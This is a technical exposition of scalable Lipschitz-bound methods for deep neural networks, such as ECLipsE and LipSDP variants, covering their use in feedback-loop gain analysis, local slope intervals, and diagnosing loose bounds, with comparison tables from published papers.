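Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split LipSDP's large matrix condition into one small condition per layer. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix that feeds layer i, Λᵢ the diagonal matrix of that layer's multiplier weights, and dwᵢ the change in its outputs. Starting from M₀ = I, they compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

Each Mᵢ satisfies dwᵢᵀMᵢdwᵢ ≤ |dx|² for every pair of network inputs, so it describes an ellipsoid containing every possible change in layer i when the input changes by a given amount. If W is the weight matrix of the output layer and M is the last matrix in the sequence, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

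This split is exact for given weights Λᵢ, but the bound loosens because ECLipsE chooses the weights one layer at a time and never revises them. It chooses each layer's weights so that the next layer's inputs can change as little as possible. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single weight for each layer and computes it from a formula, without a semidefinite program. For n layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that computation grows like n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

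The table shows some of their results for random ReLU networks on a laptop.

| Layers and width | Product of layer norms | LipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 100 | 0.346 | 0.276 (789 s) | 0.276 (36 s) | 0.310 (0.07 s) |
| 50 layers of 40 | 260.8 | 137.0 (499 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 191.7 (0.04 s) |
| 100 layers of 100 | 95.3 | no result in 15 min | 57.7 (189 s) | 74.6 (0.19 s) |

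On a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product of the layer norms. ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300.

In these networks, ECLipsE's bound is within about 1% of LipSDP's. But in the random networks of a later paper, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), it is between 1.2 and 9.1 times LipSDP's.

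| Method | 25 layers of 60, ReLU | 70 layers of 60, ELU |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 106,596 | 7.4 × 10¹³ |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 (0.05 s) | 2.8 × 10⁶ (0.13 s) |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 (44 s) | 9,118 (164 s) |
| LipSDP | 7.9 (417 s) | 1,760 (173 s), in blocks of ten layers |
| GLipSDP | 7.9 (339 s) | 201 (563 s) |

ELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that levels off for negative inputs. GLipSDP, another layer-based version of LipSDP, matched LipSDP's bound on all 20 small networks in the comparison. It is the best choice in this table for a deep, narrow network, but at a width of 80 it usually ran past the one-hour limit. The pattern suggests that choosing weights layer by layer loosens the bound most where LipSDP improves most on the product of the norms.

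A cruder split loses LipSDP's whole advantage over the product of the layer norms. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* separates LipSDP into independent problems, one per layer, and proves that each problem's solution is the squared norm of that layer's weight matrix. Combining these solutions therefore gives the same bound as multiplying the layer norms. ECLipsE gives a tighter bound because it passes a matrix, rather than just a number, from one layer to the next.

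EP-LipSDP keeps all the weights as unknowns and changes the solver. It rewrites the matrix condition as a condition on the largest eigenvalue, so that gradient-type methods can solve the problem with much less memory. The rewritten problem has the same best bound as LipSDP, but a gradient method may stop far from it. Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff, the published algorithm for EP-LipSDP, on networks with 50 layers, and its bounds were between 5 times and 2.6 million times the product of the layer norms. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) used the same algorithm on networks with up to 100 layers, and it gave the best results of any scalable method they tried. The starting point and the number of steps may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this. A simple safeguard is to also compute the product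 of the layer norms and discard any bound that exceeds it.

### Deep networks in feedback loops

Wang, Seiler and colleagues use these tools to bound a feedback loop's incremental gain, which compares two runs of the loop under different disturbances. The full problem contains one diagonal multiplier per layer and a storage function for the difference between the two runs' states. With 50 neurons per layer, solving it exhausted a laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory at 80 layers.

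The rest of the loop interacts with the network only through the network's input and output, so the proof can use an intermediate quadratic form s in their changes, dξ and dw. One condition ensures that s is negative for the network, and another ensures that the expression for the whole loop lies below s. The classical small-gain test is the special case s = |dw|²/L² − |dξ|², which describes the network only by its Lipschitz bound L. A general s can treat directions differently, so it captures more of how the network and the machine interact.

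The search for s alternates between three steps.

1. A scalable Lipschitz method fixes the multipliers of every layer but the last.
2. A small semidefinite program chooses the last layer's multiplier, the storage function and most of s.
3. Another small program improves the remaining part of s, which the next round takes as its starting point.

The size of these programs depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the depth. If ten rounds produce no proof, the method returns "unknown", which doesn't mean the full problem has no solution.

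| Treatment of the network | Scalar loop, 20 layers | Five-state loop, 20 layers | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 6.48 | 7.76 | 1.15 |
| Alternating search with EP-LipSDP | 6.51 | 7.91 | 1.23 |
| Alternating search with ECLipsE | 6.88 | 8.25 | 1.38 |
| Small gain with EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | 9.82 | 1.79 |
| Small gain with ECLipsE | 7.86 | 10.64 | 1.96 |

The entries are upper bounds on the incremental gain. In the docking example, a tanh network with two layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller. At 5,000 layers, only the closed-form relatives of ECLipsE-Fast still ran. The best of them gave 6.92 for the scalar loop with the alternating search, compared with 7.61 with small gain.

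The alternating search closes most of the gap between the small-gain bound and the full problem's bound. The gap between the full problem's bound and the true gain is unknown, because Wang and colleagues report no lower bounds and use only diagonal multipliers.

### Slope intervals for a local region

Like the interval method of Hashemi and colleagues, ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses the biases to find which neurons can switch within a region, in this case a ball of inputs with center c and radius r. The algorithm does the following at each layer.

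1. It runs the network on c to get each neuron's input there. This step uses the biases.
2. It takes the square roots of the diagonal entries of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, which bound how fast each neuron's input can change.
3. It multiplies these rates by r to get a range around the value at c.
4. It finds the smallest slope α and the largest slope β of the activation function over that range, and uses (dw − α dv)(β dv − dw) ≥ 0 in place of the constraint for slopes in [0, 1].

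Suppose a ReLU neuron in the first layer has a weight vector of length 2 and its input at c is 1.5. For r = 0.5 the range is [0.5, 2.5], so α = β = 1 and the new constraint forces dw = dv. For r = 1 the range is [−0.5, 3.5], and the neuron keeps the full interval [0, 1].

If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear on the ball, and the algorithm merges it with the next one. Each fixed slope also narrows the ranges further on, which can fix more slopes. This helps to explain a sudden drop in the bounds for a network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons:

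| Radius | Most accurate version | Closed-form version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940,000 | 18,000,000 |
| 1/5 | 85,000 | 12,000,000 |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 6,000,000 |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 2,700,000 |
| 1/625 | 0.0022 | 1,300,000 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.0015 | 600,000 |

The gradient at the center has norm 0.0015, so the last entry in the middle column is essentially exact. The closed-form version does much worse because it replaces [α, β] with [0, β] in every layer that has an undecided neuron, which discards the fact that other neurons are on.

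The middle column rises slightly from 1/125 to 1/625, although the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower intervals can never worsen the best bound of the full semidefinite program, but ECLipsE-Gen-Local doesn't find that best bound. For the same reason, its local bound for one ReLU network with 15 layers of 60 neurons was 28.3, while LipSDP's bound for all inputs was 16.2. For the network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, however, the local bound was 0.002 and LipSDP's was 7.9. A bound that holds on a region also holds on any smaller region inside it, so an engineer should compute both bounds and keep the lower.

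Two of the slope formulas printed in the 2025 paper are wrong and would make a proof that uses them unsound. For tanh on [−1, 1], the printed formula gives α = β = 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1. The ELU formula gives a constant slope γ on every negative interval, although the slope at x is γeˣ. The paper's general rule, which takes the smallest and largest derivative over the range, is correct. The paper's large-network experiments use ELU, so a reader relying on those local bounds should first check whether the code follows the general rule or the printed formula.

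Slope intervals restore only part of the information in the biases, because they can't rule out two neurons being on at the same time. In a feedback loop, they also require a proof that the signals stay inside the region used to compute the intervals.

Fixed slopes also make the complete incremental set more practical. If only k neurons in a region are undecided, the set's bound is the largest matrix norm over 2ᵏ patterns, however many neurons the network has. With 12 undecided neurons, finding the bound requires computing 4,096 norms.

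### Adding constraints between a few neurons

When too many neurons remain undecided, one option is to divide each layer into small groups and use the complete incremental set within each group. A group of five neurons has a 10 × 10 multiplier with 55 free entries, and the corner test imposes 32 conditions on 5 × 5 matrices. A layer of 100 neurons has 20 such groups, so it needs 1,100 free entries and 640 conditions, compared with 100 weights in LipSDP.

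Such groups fit the layer-by-layer method because each group's constraint involves only dwᵢ and dvᵢ = Wᵢdwᵢ₋₁. The large matrix therefore still links only neighboring layers, and the same elimination works. A group that spans several layers would generally break this structure.

In the three-neuron network from the Lipschitz analysis, using the complete set for only the two first-layer neurons gives the entire improvement from LipSDP's bound of 1.2528 to 1.1817. The complete set proves that the third neuron's input changes by at most 0.8003|dx|, and the third neuron's diagonal constraint guarantees that its output changes no more than its input. Multiplying 0.8003 by the length of the output weights, 1.4765, gives the bound of 1.1817.

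In a large network, the solver's dual solution can help us choose which pairs to treat this way. Along with the best bound, the dual problem gives a matrix of products of imaginary differences that satisfy all the current constraints. For each pair of neurons, we take the 4 × 4 block for (dv₁, dv₂, dw₁, dw₂) and solve a small semidefinite program to look for a valid multiplier M with tr(M · block) < 0. If such an M exists, the imaginary differences violate its constraint, so we add that constraint and solve for the bound again. If no pair has such an M, adding constraints on pairs can't lower the bound, because the same imaginary differences already satisfy them.

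ECLipsE doesn't solve the full problem, so it provides no such matrix. The search needs LipSDP itself, perhaps on a few consecutive layers.

There is some evidence that groups improve bounds on output ranges, since using blocks of neurons narrowed the ACAS Xu intervals, though the computation took much longer. The two papers by Xu and Sivaranjani and the one by Wang, Seiler and colleagues do not test groups or violated pairs for Lipschitz bounds or feedback loops, so the benefit for trained networks of realistic size is still unknown.

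### Finding the cause of a loose bound

The first step in diagnosing a loose bound is to find a lower bound. For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant is at least the norm of the gradient at any input where no neuron is exactly at its switching point. One can sample many inputs and then improve the best ones by local search. For a feedback loop, one can run simulations and search for disturbances that produce a large output.

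If the lower bound exceeds the proven upper bound, some constraint is invalid or the code has an error. Published numbers can fail a similar check. The 2024 ECLipsE paper names CPLip, an older method, as the most accurate for small networks, and reports a CPLip bound of 0.469 for a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. For one hidden layer and one output, LipSDP's bound is at most √(π/2) times the largest norm over all activation patterns. LipSDP gives 0.856 for this network, so that norm is at least 0.683, and some choice of biases attains it. CPLip uses only the weights, so its bound must hold for every choice of biases, and a correct calculation can't give 0.469. Twice that value would be plausible, which suggests a missing factor of 2.

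If the bounds are consistent but far apart, the next step is to take a subnetwork with perhaps ten neurons. In a local region, one can replace the other neurons by their slopes at the center. Four upper bounds on the subnetwork's Lipschitz constant, each at most as large as the one after it, then separate the causes:

1. the largest norm over all on-off patterns, which is the exact bound of the complete incremental set;
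2. the bound from the relaxed complete set;
3. the bound from diagonal multipliers, with all weights chosen together;
4. the bound from the scalable method used on the full network.

The ratio between neighboring numbers measures one kind of loss, and multiplying the ratios gives the total.

| Where the large ratio appears | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Between the true constant and the pattern norm | Forgotten biases | Use local slope intervals, split the region, or keep both copies of the network |
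| Between the pattern norm and the relaxed complete set | Copositivity relaxation | Use the corner test, a higher level of the hierarchy, or the patterns themselves |
| Between the relaxed complete set and diagonal multipliers | Missing constraints | Add small groups or violated pairs |
| Between diagonal multipliers and the scalable method | Weights chosen layer by layer, or a solver that stopped early | Choose the weights of several layers together, or run the solver longer |

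A gap between the upper and lower bounds can arise because the upper bound ignores the biases or because the search for a lower bound was weak. For a ReLU subnetwork, a linear program can distinguish these causes. Once we fix an activation pattern, every neuron's input is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the pattern occurs exactly when a set of linear inequalities has a solution. We check the patterns in decreasing order of Jacobian norm, and the first one that occurs on a region with nonempty interior gives the true Lipschitz constant. In the earlier example Φ(x − 1) − Φ(−x − 1), the pattern with norm 2 fails this check and one with norm 1 passes, so the biases account for the whole gap.

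In the two smallest trained MaxMin networks of Pauli, Havens and colleagues, the pattern norm exceeds the largest sampled gradient by 5% and 9%. In each network, this is more than the semidefinite bound exceeds the pattern norm, so a better search or information about the biases could close more of the gap between the bound and the sampled gradient than any further constraint on differences.

These ratios guide the choice of method but don't prove anything about the full network. Repeating the comparison on subnetworks of two or three different depths is useful because losses can grow with depth, as ECLipsE's results show.

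In feedback loops, the storage function can also make the bound loose. With at most four neurons, the relaxed sign-pattern description is exact, so any gap between its bound and the true gain must come from proving the bound one step at a time with a quadratic storage function. Filters that store past values, or stacked time steps, address this. In the two-neuron loop, the complete set couldn't prove a gain below 4.017, and filters lowered the bound to 1.136. If the sign-pattern description gives a better result than the single-matrix one, the relaxation is making the bound loose. This happened in the four-neuron loop, where the limit on α rose from 0.699 to 1.1016. For a deep network inside a loop, comparing small gain, the alternating search and the full problem on a shallower version shows how much accuracy summarizing the network loses.
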